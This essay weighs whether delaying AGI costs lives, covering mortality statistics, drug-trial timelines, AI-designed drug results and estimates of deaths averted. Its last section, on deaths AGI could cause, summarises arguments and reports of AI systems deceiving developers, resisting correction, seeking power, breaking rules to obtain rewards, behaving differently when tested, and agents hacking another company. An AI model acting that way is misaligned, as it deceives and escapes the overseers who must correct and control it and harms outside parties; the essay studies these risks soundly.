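# Would AGI reduce or increase deaths, and who has to prove it

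## The claim that delaying AGI costs lives, and how to state it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled humans. A single system could plan a drug trial, draft the patent and audit the company's accounts. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. It might find in a week a drug that the best laboratories would need decades to find. Some people argue that AGI, or the superintelligence they expect to follow it, would cure most diseases and slow or reverse ageing. If they are right, delaying AGI would also delay these treatments, and people would die waiting for them. Supporters of the argument usually put the toll at 150,000 to 170,000 deaths for each day of delay, which is the total number of people who die in the world each day.

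Others answer that AGI could kill as many people as it saves, or everyone, and that such a large promised benefit requires strong evidence before anyone acts on it. Nobody can weigh the two positions until both are stated precisely. "Delay costs lives" is not yet precise, because people use the phrase for several different claims.

### Where the claim comes from

The worry that slow technology wastes lives is older than today's AI companies. *Astronomical Waste*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), estimated what humanity loses by delaying the settlement of other star systems. Its most cautious figure was over ten trillion potential human lives for every second of delay, counting people who would never exist rather than living people who would die waiting. Bostrom still put safety ahead of speed. He concluded that cutting existential risk (the risk of an event that wipes out intelligent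 life from Earth or permanently cripples its prospects) by one percentage point would justify a delay of over 10 million years. Galaxies last for billions of years, so one extra percentage point of probability that humanity settles them is worth about one per cent of that time, far more than the years or decades by which people could realistically delay settlement.

That reasoning takes the impersonal view, which also counts people who may come to exist only because of our choice. The person-affecting view counts only people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. If humanity died out next year, the loss would include every later generation on the impersonal view, but only the victims' own remaining years on the person-affecting view. Bostrom noted in 2003 that the person-affecting view favours speed much more. People who hold it want humanity to survive, but they also want those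 now alive to live until the benefits come, so they have to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe. The present-day claim about AGI is a version of the concern that people now alive will die before the benefits come.

The claim reached a wider public in 2023, when calls for a moratorium on AI development drew an angry reply on Twitter on behalf of people with terminal illnesses. *The costs of caution*, a post by Cotra and Piper on the blog Planned Obsolescence, took the reply seriously. It noted that about 150,000 people die every day and that sufficiently advanced medicine could prevent nearly all of those deaths in some sense. Tens of thousands of top biomedical researchers work now, and AI might supply hundreds of millions, all better than any human. A reader who expected a cure for cancer in 2200 should then see a good chance of one within years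 of AI that can do the research. The post still favoured slowing AI development, because the risk of an irrecoverable catastrophe seemed too high.

The investor Marc Andreessen dropped that reservation in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023, writing that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" (quoted in Fortune, 2023) and likening the resulting deaths to murder. A second Fortune (2023) article, published a day later, raised two questions that still apply: whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine, and what Andreessen would say about the lives that AI could just as theoretically end.

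*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) is the most careful defence of the claim so far. This time Bostrom counted only existing people. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had argued in a 2025 book that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom replied that one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since 170,000 people die each day. He compared humanity to a heart patient considering a dangerous operation, and built a mathematical model of when to take the risk.

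In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs the leading AI company Anthropic, called on developers to slow the pace at which they improve their models. He repeated his belief that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years, and recalled that his own father had died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. But he thinks an extra year or two, if used well, could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. Governments and companies now have to work out what would be lost by waiting that long.

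The question also has rhetorical uses. The Center for Humane Technology described one when introducing an interview with the physician Emilia Javorsky. If superintelligence really can cure cancer, the argument goes, then anyone who wants to slow it down for any reason is essentially letting people die. Javorsky disputes the premise that superintelligence can cure cancer.

### How many people die, and of what

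The figures of 150,000 and 170,000 deaths a day, or about 55 million and 62 million a year, are both real but come from different years. The standard source is the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024*, which Statistics Times (2025) tabulates by year. That edition is still current, and Our World in Data's *Number of deaths* (2024) gives July 2027 as the expected date of the next update. The UN estimates that the world passed 150,000 deaths a day in 2012 and was close to 170,000 from 2022 to 2024. For 2026 it projects 174,349 a day, or 63.6 million over the year. Using 150,000 today therefore understates daily deaths by about a seventh, which weakens the claim.

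The World Health Organization makes its own estimates, and these sort the deaths by cause. According to WHO's *The top 10 causes of death* (2026), 61 million people died in 2023. The seven largest causes were these:

| Cause | Deaths in 2023 | Share of all deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Ischaemic heart disease (narrowed heart arteries) | 9.5 million | 16% |
| Stroke | 6.8 million | 11% |
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (lasting lung damage) | 3.6 million | 6% |
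| Lower respiratory infections such as pneumonia | 2.7 million | 4% |
| Alzheimer's disease and other dementias | 2.1 million | 3% |
| Diabetes | 2.0 million | 3% |
| Cancers of the windpipe, bronchi and lungs | 1.8 million | 3% |

Eight of the ten leading causes of death were noncommunicable diseases, most of which become more common with age. Curing any one of them would not reduce total deaths very much. If heart disease disappeared, 84% of the deaths would remain, and the people spared would still face the other causes. The strong form of the claim therefore depends on AGI treating ageing itself. A cure for cancer, though prominent in the debate, would not be nearly enough.

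### Why a count of deaths misleads

Everyone dies eventually, so "saving a life" always means postponing a death. Medicine changes when people die and what they die of. By WHO's count, deaths from ischaemic heart disease in high-income countries fell by 18% between 2000 and 2023 and deaths from stroke fell by 26%, while deaths from dementia nearly quadrupled. WHO attributes the rising deaths from most leading diseases in those countries mainly to ageing populations, so the increase is not a sign that medicine failed. According to UN projections reported in Global Issues' *Growing or shrinking?* (2024), people aged 80 or over made up 17% of deaths worldwide in 1995 and will make up more than half by the late 2050s.

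The total number of deaths also changes for reasons unrelated to danger. Yearly deaths rose 27% between 1950 and 2023, from about 48.5 million to about 61.7 million, because there were far more people. The death rate fell over the same period from 19.4 to 7.6 per thousand people, so the higher total doesn't mean that medicine failed. The UN expects yearly deaths to keep rising, to 122.9 million in 2100, as large generations grow old.

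The problem with counting deaths is clearest in the case of extinction. The UN's figures for 2026 imply a world population of about 8.3 billion, so an event that killed everyone this year would cause about 8.3 billion deaths. The UN's projected deaths for 2026 to 2100, which assume no such event, add up to about 7.5 billion. A count of deaths therefore puts human extinction within about ten per cent of the ordinary course of the century. If the count covers all future time, extinction even appears to reduce deaths, because people who never come into existence never die.

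The remedy is to count life-years. A life-year is one year lived by one person. A drug that saves a five-year-old from an infection adds 70 life-years if the child lives to 75, while the same drug adds three if it keeps an 85-year-old alive to 88. A count of deaths treats the two cases as equal. Counting life-years also distinguishes extinction from an ordinary century. Bostrom estimated in 2003 that sudden extinction would cut an average of about 40 years from each current life, and he used the same round figure for remaining life expectancy in 2026. For 8.3 billion people, that is a loss of about 330 billion life-years that would not occur in an ordinary century.

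Life-years also have faults. A year in pain counts for as much as a year in good health, unless one weights the years by quality, as health economists often do. And the number of years a person loses by dying depends on how long they would otherwise have lived, which is in dispute. The 85-year-old patient loses three years if medicine stays as it is. If AGI were about to halt ageing, she might lose more than a thousand, as in Bostrom's 2026 model. Whoever states the claim in life-years has to choose between these assumptions, though using life-years does not show which is right.

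### What an exact claim has to fix

The claim "delaying AGI costs lives" is too vague to be true or false until we specify what the delay is compared with, whose deaths count, over what period, and in which unit.

The number of deaths attributed to delaying AGI depends mostly on the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened otherwise. If a patient takes a pill and recovers from a cold that would have cleared up anyway, the pill had no benefit. Launching AGI (putting it into wide use) can be compared with at least three alternatives: never launching it, launching it later, or relying for now on narrower AI, such as tools built for drug discovery. These comparisons give very different answers. Never launching AGI would give up its entire benefit in postponed deaths, whereas launching it a year late would give up about a year's worth. Debaters often switch between the two, citing the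 gains from having AGI at all against a proposal that would only delay it. Amodei states explicitly that pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress.

The second of Fortune's critics had a point about the comparison with narrower AI. If the systems that might cure diseases can advance while the systems that might kill people are delayed, fewer people die because of the delay. How many fewer depends on whether the two kinds of system can be separated. If finding the cures requires a system that can do all of a scientist's work, pausing general systems also delays the cures. Bostrom allows that a breakthrough against ageing could come from specialised AI, or from research without AI, and that the best date for launching AGI could then be considerably later. He thinks this more plausible if AGI is still several decades away.

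Bostrom's two papers together show that choosing a person-affecting or an impersonal view of whose deaths count can reverse the verdict on delay. He also observes that, among people now alive, the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch than people who are comfortable and secure, who can wait for a safer one.

The period matters because the harms and benefits would come at different times. Over five years, a launch would seem to bring almost nothing but risk, since few new treatments would have passed trials and reached wide use. Over a century, the benefits would have time to arrive, but so would any medical advances that would have happened without AGI.

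With all four fixed, the claim might read: *launching AGI in 2031 instead of 2030, while ordinary medical research and narrower AI carry on, would reduce the expected number of life-years that people alive today have left to live.* "Expected" refers to expected value, the sum of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability. For example, a rescue with a one-in-ten chance of saving 1,000 people saves 100 in expectation. The sum here includes both the small chance of an enormous loss and the larger chance of an enormous gain. The opposing claim changes "reduce" to "increase", on the ground that the extra year would make a catastrophe less likely, so the two sides disagree about the same quantity.

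### The premises behind the slogan

Arguments about AI tend to leave a good deal unsaid. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used a group of language models to take apart 1,943 conclusions that guests had put forward on the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-running interview programme. For 76% of the conclusions the supporting argument needed at least one premise that the speaker never stated. Speakers made 95% of their forecasts explicit, but they left about a third of their causal claims unspoken. Reading unspoken premises into a transcript takes interpretation, even with two human coders checking a sample of thirty speakers, and a single podcast is a narrow sample of the debate. The pattern fits the slogan about delay very well all the same. Its users state the forecast, that AGI will save lives, and skip the causal steps in between. There are five:

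1. AGI works: developers succeed in building it, and it does what they want.
2. Cures follow: more intelligence is what medicine lacks, and the diseases and ageing give way to it.
3. The cures arrive fast.
4. The cures reach the people who would otherwise die.
5. Delay moves the whole sequence back one for one, so that a year's wait for AGI is a year's wait for every cure.

A little algebra shows what each step contributes. Let *D* be the number of deaths in a year, *p* the probability that AGI works, *c* the share of those deaths that its cures could postpone, *r* the share of the patients concerned whom the cures reach, and *s* the number of years by which the cures slip for each year of delay. The expected number of deaths that one year of delay fails to postpone is then

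*D × p × c × r × s*.

Quoting the full 170,000 deaths a day assumes that *p*, *c*, *r* and *s* all equal 1. If each were 0.8 instead, a value chosen only for illustration, the 2026 figure would fall from 63.6 million deaths to 26 million. That is still a vast number, so the exercise doesn't show that delay does little harm. But mild doubt about each step removes well over half of the total, even without counting any deaths AGI might cause.

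The formula has no separate variable for the speed of the cures because that speed determines which year's deaths count as *D*. If AGI arrives in 2030 and its cures arrive ten years later, a year's delay would leave the people who die in 2040 untreated. The UN projects 80 million deaths for that year. People who die this week would die with or without the delay. So even if every premise holds, it is wrong to say that pausing AI today causes 170,000 deaths today, although the correct figure may be larger. Slow cures also give other medicine time to develop treatments first, which lowers *c*.

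Bostrom thinks systems just short of AGI are unlikely to cut death rates quickly, since many medical innovations must pass extensive clinical trials and then need more time to spread across the world. He also declines to draw an exact line between AGI and superintelligence, because he says his argument does not depend on where it falls. The line does matter, however, for the claim that delaying AGI costs lives. For example, Bostrom expects superintelligence to regrow the lost neurons of an Alzheimer's patient. Anyone who cites this as a benefit lost by delaying AGI assumes that superintelligence would follow promptly from AGI.

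The record on whether cures reach people is mixed. In low-income countries, seven of the ten leading causes of death in 2023 were communicable diseases. Lower respiratory infections, many of which antibiotics can treat, killed over 350,000 people there every year from 2000 to 2023, with no notable decline. But deaths from HIV and AIDS in the same countries fell by 62% over that time as treatment spread. So medicines do reach poor people, but it can take twenty years, and for some diseases it has hardly happened.

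The remaining assumption, the one-for-one shift, would fail if something other than intelligence set the pace. If hospitals and regulators could test only so many drugs a year, AI-designed drugs would queue up, and adding to the queue a year earlier might bring the last of them to patients only a few months sooner. A badly designed pause could also cause a delay longer than the pause itself, for instance if research teams broke up and had to form again.

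People who want a delay also rely on an unstated assumption, that a year of delay produces a year's worth of progress on safety. Amodei, who is unusually open about this assumption, thinks calls for a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers, and nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. He thinks today's models have changed that. If he is wrong, people would die during the delay without it making anyone safer.

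## Estimating the deaths AGI could prevent

People who expect AGI to save lives on a huge scale usually start from the number of researchers it would supply. Cotra and Piper estimated that AI able to do a scientist's whole job would put more than a thousand times today's effort into the diseases that cause most deaths. They argued that every field of medicine has dozens of useful problems that nobody works on because there are too few scientists. They also expected AI researchers to be better than people at designing experiments and getting through bureaucracy, so they weren't assuming that only a shortage of ideas holds medicine back.

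Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) uses a smaller multiplier. As quoted in *Dario Amodei on powerful AI* (2024), he predicted that AI would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, roughly a tenfold acceleration. McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress* lists the cures he imagined, which cover nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and most cancers. An extract by AI for Less Suffering adds his guess that lifespan would double to 150, which he called "on trend" because life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the twentieth century. Amodei's main reason for expecting faster progress is that very few researchers make most of the great discoveries, often several each, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. He was very sceptical that AI could deliver a century of progress in a single year, so his forecast already allows for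 some delay in the physical world.

Amodei's earlier essay counted the years to these cures from the arrival of powerful AI. In September 2026 he wrote of cures in "the next 5–10 years", which counts from the time of writing. If AGI arrived in 2030, the earlier forecast would put the cures between 2035 and 2040, and the later one between 2031 and 2036. Most patients would receive a cure only some time after it was developed.

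Bostrom argues that a superintelligence that did what its makers wanted could also save lives outside medicine, by helping governments avoid wars and counter new bioweapons and by preventing accidents and suicides. He acknowledges that these gains would be small in an ordinary year, since most people die of ageing and disease. They matter more for rare disasters. Suppose, for illustration, that each year carries a 1% chance of a pandemic that kills 50 million people. The expected toll is then 500,000 deaths a year, a little under 1% of all deaths, and halving the risk would save an expected 250,000 lives a year. The risk would have to be many times higher before protection from disasters saved as many lives as a cure for heart disease.

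### From an idea to a patient

A new drug goes through a fixed series of stages before it reaches patients. The pass rates below for human trials and approval come from an analysis of 10,954 programmes between 2014 and 2023 by Citeline, a company that tracks drug development. The trial lengths come from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator, as given in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). The other entries are rough, typical values.

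| Stage | Usual time | Share that passes | What AGI could speed up | What would stay slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea and design of a molecule | 2.5–4 years | Few | Choosing a target in the body, designing the molecule | Growing cells and running assays |
| Laboratory and animal tests | 1–2 years | About 5%, counting the stage above | Predicting which molecules are poisonous | Waiting for effects in living animals |
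| Phase I: safety, in 20–100 people | Several months | 47% | Choosing doses, paperwork | Watching for side effects |
| Phase II: signs of benefit, in up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | 28% | Choosing the disease and the patients | Recruiting, waiting for the disease to respond |
| Phase III: proof of benefit, in 300–3,000 patients | 1–4 years | 55% | Trial design, finding hospitals, analysis | Recruiting, waiting for enough strokes, fractures or deaths |
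| Approval | 6–12 months | 92% | Writing and checking the application | Decisions that regulators must answer for |
| Manufacture and delivery | Years to decades | – | Planning factories and supply chains | Building them, training staff, paying |

Multiplying the pass rates for each stage from Phase I to approval gives 6.7%, so about one in fifteen drugs that enter human trials reaches the market. An AI that selected only drugs that would be approved would therefore increase the number of approvals per drug tested fifteenfold, but it would speed up the trials much less.

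In the table, the three phases add up to seven years at most. The median for clinical development was 10 years in 2025, according to *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026) by IQVIA, a company that runs trials and sells data to drug makers. Much of the extra time goes on recruiting patients and on the gaps between trials. Recruitment alone took a median of more than 16 months in 2025, according to IQVIA's *Therapeutic Areas Driving Clinical Trial Growth* (2026). The median for clinical development fell from 9.7 years in 2023 to 8.9 in 2024, then rose to 10 in 2025, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026).

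AI has sped up the early part of drug development. Insilico Medicine, a drug company built around AI, took 12 to 18 months to get from the start of a project to a candidate drug, compared with the usual 2.5 to 4 years, according to figures in BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*. That saves about two years, but clinical development takes another ten, so the total time falls by roughly 15%. Even designing the drug instantly would cut the total by only a quarter.

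So the dispute is about trials. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei speculated that trials might take about one year once AI designs better drugs. Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), replies that he confuses the chance that a trial succeeds with the time it takes. A better drug raises the chance of success, but researchers still need just as long to recruit a thousand patients and to wait for a slow disease to progress enough to show whether the drug has held it back.

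Her best example is osteoporosis, which weakens the bones of many older women. Researchers have an unusually good animal model for it, a rat without ovaries, and 83.7% of Phase III trials for the disease succeed, compared with an average of about 58% for all diseases. Yet only two drugs are in late-stage development, which suggests that a lack of good candidates is not the main obstacle. Fractures are rare even among people at high risk, so a trial must follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, at a cost of $500 million to $1 billion, to show that a drug prevents them.

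Drugs for ageing are even harder to test, because a trial that showed directly that a drug extends life would have to follow large numbers of people for decades. Trials could instead use a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as bone density or blood pressure that predicts the outcome doctors care about. AGI might well find good surrogates, but regulators would still have to accept them. According to Teslo, the effort to qualify bone density as a surrogate for fractures took 12 years, mainly because the data were scattered among companies, nobody had much reason to pay for the work, and the approval process was long and opaque. A government could remove these obstacles without AGI, and they might remain even after AGI arrives.

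The covid vaccines are the best evidence that new treatments can be tested much faster. Moderna settled the design of its vaccine in January 2020, within days of the publication of the virus's genome, and American regulators authorised it that December. Trials that normally take years took months, because governments paid for factories in advance, volunteers were plentiful and infections were common enough to show quickly whether the vaccine worked. The vaccine still needed eleven months after a very short design stage, but that is far less than ten years. People might treat a cure for cancer with the same urgency if they were convinced that one was at hand.

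Slow trials do little to weaken the long-run case, either. If a cure for cancer would otherwise have come in 2200 and AGI designs it in 2035, the cure still arrives 155 years early after ten years of testing. The people harmed by slow trials are those already old or ill when AGI arrives, and they are also the people the slogan about daily deaths refers to.

### What AI-designed drugs have achieved so far

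No drug that AI discovered or designed had full FDA approval as of October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026). The closest is zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis. Takeda (2026), the company developing it, reported two Phase III trials in which about 70% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, against about 12% on a placebo and 31% on apremilast, the comparison drug. Takeda expects the FDA's decision in the first quarter of 2027. However, psoriasis rarely kills, and it is doubtful that zasocitinib should be called an AI drug. Nimbus, the firm that discovered the compound, combined machine learning with older physics-based simulation, and AIAIAI.FYI reports that Nimbus's head of research rejects the phrase "first AI-approved drug" for a compound found in 2020.

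Rentosertib is a purer case because Insilico used AI both to choose the protein to target and to design the molecule. The drug is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and is often fatal. In a 12-week Phase IIa trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98.4 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 on the placebo. That is encouraging, but the trial was short and small. Phase III began in September 2026. According to City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026), it will treat 320 patients at 47 Chinese sites for 52 weeks each and should run for more than three years, until the end of 2029. Its main measure is lung capacity, so even a clear success would be only indirect evidence that the drug helps patients live longer.

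Other AI-discovered drugs have failed. Verge Genomics' drug for the nerve disease ALS got no further than an early trial, according to Bilodeau (2026), *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* Isomorphic Labs, one of the richest companies in the field, has raised at least $7.7 billion but has not yet tested a drug in humans, according to BioSpace's *Summit's rejection, Isomorphic's record $5B raise, obesity and Alzheimer's in the spotlight*.

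Success rates across many drugs are better evidence than the results of single drugs. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), the first analysis of the question, found that 80–90% of AI-discovered molecules passed Phase I, far above the usual rate. About 40% passed Phase II, where a drug must show signs of working. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, used a fairer test, comparing small companies' AI-enabled programmes with similar programmes without AI. The AI-enabled programmes had a substantial advantage in Phase I, where 75% succeeded, but none in Phase II. Too few had reached Phase III to analyse.

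Whether a 40% success rate in Phase II is an improvement depends on the comparison. The 2024 analysis called it comparable to historical averages. It is well above the current industry average of 29%, which BioSpace reports from the data firm PitchBook, and PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* puts AI drug developers' success rate even higher, at 45%. But PitchBook counted only ten completed trials by AI-focused companies. If all ten were Phase II trials, a 40% rate would mean four successes, compared with about three at the industry average. Even at that average rate, four or more would succeed by chance about a third of the time. Insilico's own co-chief executive, Ren Feng, told City News Service that AI-developed drugs have not yet shown a higher clinical success rate.

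If we take the results at face value and assume that AI drugs pass Phase I 85% of the time, pass Phase II at Citeline's rate of 28%, and do no better than other drugs after that, about 12% would reach the market instead of 6.7%. If 40% passed Phase II, 17% would reach the market. Companies would get two or three times as many medicines from the same number of candidates. That would be a very large gain for medicine, but far short of curing most diseases within ten years.

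Claims that AI makes discoveries by itself need separate checking. In September 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's claim that its model Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen then told the New York Times that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If the group is right, Claude may have contributed something useful, but the group did the four years of work. An enzyme system is also at the top of the table above, regardless of who found it.

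The drugs now finishing trials were developed with software from about 2020, so poor results would be weak evidence about the systems of 2026 and even weaker evidence about a system that could do all of a scientist's work. Trial results will always reflect AI tools that are years out of date. AGI could also take on tasks that a molecule-design program cannot, such as finding out why a trial is recruiting slowly.

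Still, AI has helped most in finding molecules that patients can tolerate and least in finding ones that treat the disease. Michael Levitt, who shared the 2013 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, told the same Shanghai meeting as Ren that science has good computer models of atoms and proteins but none of patients. Teslo thinks AI lacks data from human beings, which only trials can supply, so AI and trials each depend on the other to improve. AGI could design more informative experiments, but it would still have to wait for patients' bodies to respond. Levitt is more hopeful, though, and would not be surprised if Phase III results were predictable in five years.

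### Driverless cars, where AI already affects injuries

Researchers have directly measured AI reducing serious harm on the roads, which they have not yet done in drug development. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (2025), Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo, a driverless-taxi company, compared the crash rates of the company's cars with those of human drivers in the same areas. Over 56.7 million miles in four American cities with nobody at the wheel, the cars had about 85% fewer crashes involving a suspected serious or fatal injury, and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians.

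The company was assessing its own safety record, although it published its method and used crash reports that it must file by law. The bigger limitation is that the study covered too few miles to measure a difference in deaths. Americans die on the roads at a rate of about 1.3 per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have caused fewer than one death over the distance studied. It is reasonable to infer fewer deaths from fewer serious injuries, but the study did not show this directly.

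Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year worldwide, just under 2% of all deaths. If driverless cars cut these deaths by 85% everywhere, they would prevent about a million a year, or about 1.6% of deaths from all causes. That would require replacing most of the world's vehicles, including the motorcycles and old lorries of the countries where most road deaths occur. Google began its driverless-car project in 2009, and by 2025 the cars were carrying passengers in only a handful of cities.

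Cars were in some ways an easy case because engineers get evidence from every mile within seconds and can correct the software across the whole fleet at once. Evidence on a drug against ageing would take years to gather, one patient at a time. Driverless cars therefore show that narrow AI can make a dangerous activity much safer where feedback is quick, but they give little reason to expect the same pace in medicine.

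### Treatments that exist and do not reach people

A cure also has to reach patients, and existing cures often don't, which should worry anyone optimistic about how many deaths AGI would prevent. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, mostly small children in Africa, although bed nets prevent many infections and a short course of cheap pills cures most of the rest. Tuberculosis kills more than 1.2 million a year, although about six months of antibiotics usually cures it. Cotra and Piper's post mentions five million families a year who lose a child under five. Many of those children die of pneumonia, diarrhoea or birth complications that hospitals in rich countries routinely treat. Allowing for overlap, these groups make up roughly a tenth of all deaths. Some of these deaths would be hard to prevent anywhere, so making full use of existing medicine in these groups would prevent at most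 a tenth of all deaths.

People have long known how to prevent these deaths, so a lack of knowledge does not explain them. Critics conclude that companies would sell AGI's cures to those who can pay, and that AGI might extend the lives of the rich while children continued to die of malaria. Covid vaccines also went mainly to richer countries at first, and by the end of 2021 only about one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

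One reply is that AGI could also lower the cost of delivering care. A nurse using AGI on a phone could diagnose patients as well as a specialist. Health ministries could use it to predict which clinics will run out of antibiotics next month, and robots might eventually run cheap factories near patients. If AGI also made poor countries much richer, as Amodei hopes, they could pay for their own clinics. The fall in HIV deaths in low-income countries shows that drugs can reach poor patients once the drugs are cheap and someone funds their delivery.

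This is a good reply to the claim that the poor would get nothing, but a much weaker reason to expect them to get the cures quickly. The fall in HIV deaths took two decades and a great deal of foreign aid. A nurse can get guidance from a phone, but somebody still has to hire her, pay her and keep the road to the clinic open. Where war or bad government keeps people from getting treatment, cheaper medicine solves only part of the problem.

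### Low, middle and high estimates for the first ten years

Even Bostrom, who defends an early launch, expects little from medicine in the years just before AGI. If death rates change sharply around the time AGI becomes possible, he thinks they are more likely to rise than fall, since near-AGI systems could spread bioweapons or provoke wars. Yet his model of a successful launch has the death rate drop at once to a much lower level. These two positions don't contradict each other, because superintelligence might test drugs in ways nobody has thought of. But drug trials and supply chains would still exist the day after launch, and an estimate for the first decade has to include them.

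The estimates below assume that AGI launches in 2030, does what its developers want, and kills nobody. They exclude deaths that ordinary medical progress would have averted anyway. A death counts as averted if it does not happen in the year it otherwise would have, which overstates the benefit of treatments that add only a few months. Interpolating between the UN's projections for 2026 and 2040 gives about 750 million deaths over the ten years after launch.

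Each estimate has two parts. New treatments avert nothing until some year *L*, after which their effect grows in a straight line to a share *A* of all deaths in year 10. Averaged over the decade, they avert

*A × (10 − L) / 20*.

Here *A* is the share of deaths that the treatments could postpone, multiplied by the share of patients they reach. The second part of the estimate covers better use of existing treatments and safer roads. These improvements can begin at launch, so *L* is zero and the average is half the year-10 value. They could prevent at most about 12% of deaths, made up of 10% from child deaths, tuberculosis and malaria, and 2% from road crashes. AGI prevents a quarter of these deaths in the low estimate, half in the middle estimate, and all of them in the high estimate.

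| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| New treatments begin to reach patients | After year 10 | Year 5 | Year 2 |
| Deaths they could postpone, by year 10 | – | 40% | 80% |
| Patients they reach, by year 10 | – | 50% | 80% |
| New treatments: deaths averted in year 10 | 0% | 20% | 64% |
| Existing treatments and safer roads: deaths averted in year 10 | 3% | 6% | 12% |
| **Average share of yearly deaths averted over the decade** | **1.5%** | **8%** | **32%** |
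| Deaths averted over the decade | 11 million | 60 million | 240 million |

The inputs are judgements, and readers who disagree with one can replace it and recalculate. The low estimate assumes that AGI cannot shorten clinical development, which now takes a median of ten years. Even the middle estimate assumes that AGI designs its drugs almost at once and that testing takes about half as long as now, through surrogate endpoints and something like the urgency of 2020. The high estimate requires Amodei's one-year trials to become normal, regulators to approve treatments for ageing without decades of proof, and four-fifths of the world's patients to receive them within eight years. HIV drugs, despite strong political backing, took more than twice that long to cut deaths in poor countries by less than two-thirds.

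The 2026 evidence best fits a figure between the low and middle estimates. That evidence comes from tools far weaker than AGI, so the high estimate remains possible, but its supporters have to explain how trials would become so much shorter. The total depends heavily on when treatments arrive. In the middle case, if new treatments arrived in year 8 instead of year 5 but still caught up by year 10, the average would fall from 8% to 5%.

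A ten-year window also leaves out most of what optimists hope for. In the middle case, AGI prevents 26% of deaths in year 10, more than three times the average for the decade, and the share is still rising.

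## Estimating the deaths AGI could cause

The estimates of deaths prevented assume that AGI kills nobody. People who want to slow AI development reject that assumption. They argue that a system able to cure most diseases could also kill on the same scale, because people might use it as a weapon or because it might pursue goals of its own.

### Abilities that serve both cures and weapons

To cure most diseases within a decade, AGI would need to understand the human body deeply, direct laboratories, and coordinate projects involving thousands of people and machines. All of these abilities also have harmful uses. Knowing how the immune system works helps in designing both vaccines and viruses that evade them, and a system that can run a laboratory for a hospital can also run one for an army. So anyone who expects AGI to make a century of progress in biology in ten years can't dismiss the danger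 by saying that AI is only software.

Pessimists who doubt AGI's cures because experiments are slow and often fail should have some of the same doubts about its weapons. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, doubts that an AI could easily build a deadly virus. He said in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that every part and every step has to be right or the whole thing collapses, and that if this were easy, drug design would be easy too.

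The symmetry is weaker for actual deaths than for abilities. Harm is easier in some ways. Much of a drug's ten years in clinical development goes to proving that it is safe and effective, which an attacker doesn't have to do. A poison also only has to damage the body, which is easier than correcting one fault without harming the rest, as a medicine must.

Other differences favour the cures. Almost everyone wants them, and very few people want mass death. Companies and governments would pay to spread a cure, while police forces and AI developers would try to stop a weapon. Defenders could also use AGI to spot outbreaks and design vaccines, but it is less clear whether they could keep up. Even the covid vaccines, which were developed unusually fast, arrived long after the virus had spread around the world. The rarity of people who want mass death would also offer no protection if the attacker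 were the AI itself, running on its developers' computers.

In a single year, AGI could prevent at most the deaths that would otherwise happen, currently about 64 million, but it could kill everyone alive, about 8.3 billion people. That equals 130 years of deaths at the current rate. A 1% chance of killing everyone therefore means 83 million expected deaths, more than the 60 million that AGI would avert over its first ten years in the middle estimate. A fair comparison would count life-years and cover a longer period, but on these figures critics can have a serious case without thinking that a catastrophe is likely.

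### Loss of control

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, list several ways advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, including war, engineered pathogens, cyberattacks and economic upheaval. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, but they think humanity could probably survive all of these catastrophes. They are more afraid of an AI capable enough to take power from humans permanently.

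The argument for this fear starts with how AI systems are trained. Developers reward the behaviour they want rather than writing a system's goals line by line, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that a system that behaved well in training might therefore act differently once in use. Whatever its goals, it would be more likely to achieve them if it had more power and resources and if nobody switched it off. It could therefore deceive its developers and resist correction without any hostility to people, which the paper illustrates with Stephen Hawking's comparison to engineers who flood an anthill to build a dam.

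Some of this behaviour already occurs on a small scale. Rendall and colleagues cite systems that knowingly break rules to obtain a reward, and systems that recognise when they are being tested and sometimes change their actions. AI agents also attacked outside computer systems in 2026, though nobody reported any deaths. In one case, about 700 OpenAI agents hacked another company to solve a problem, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

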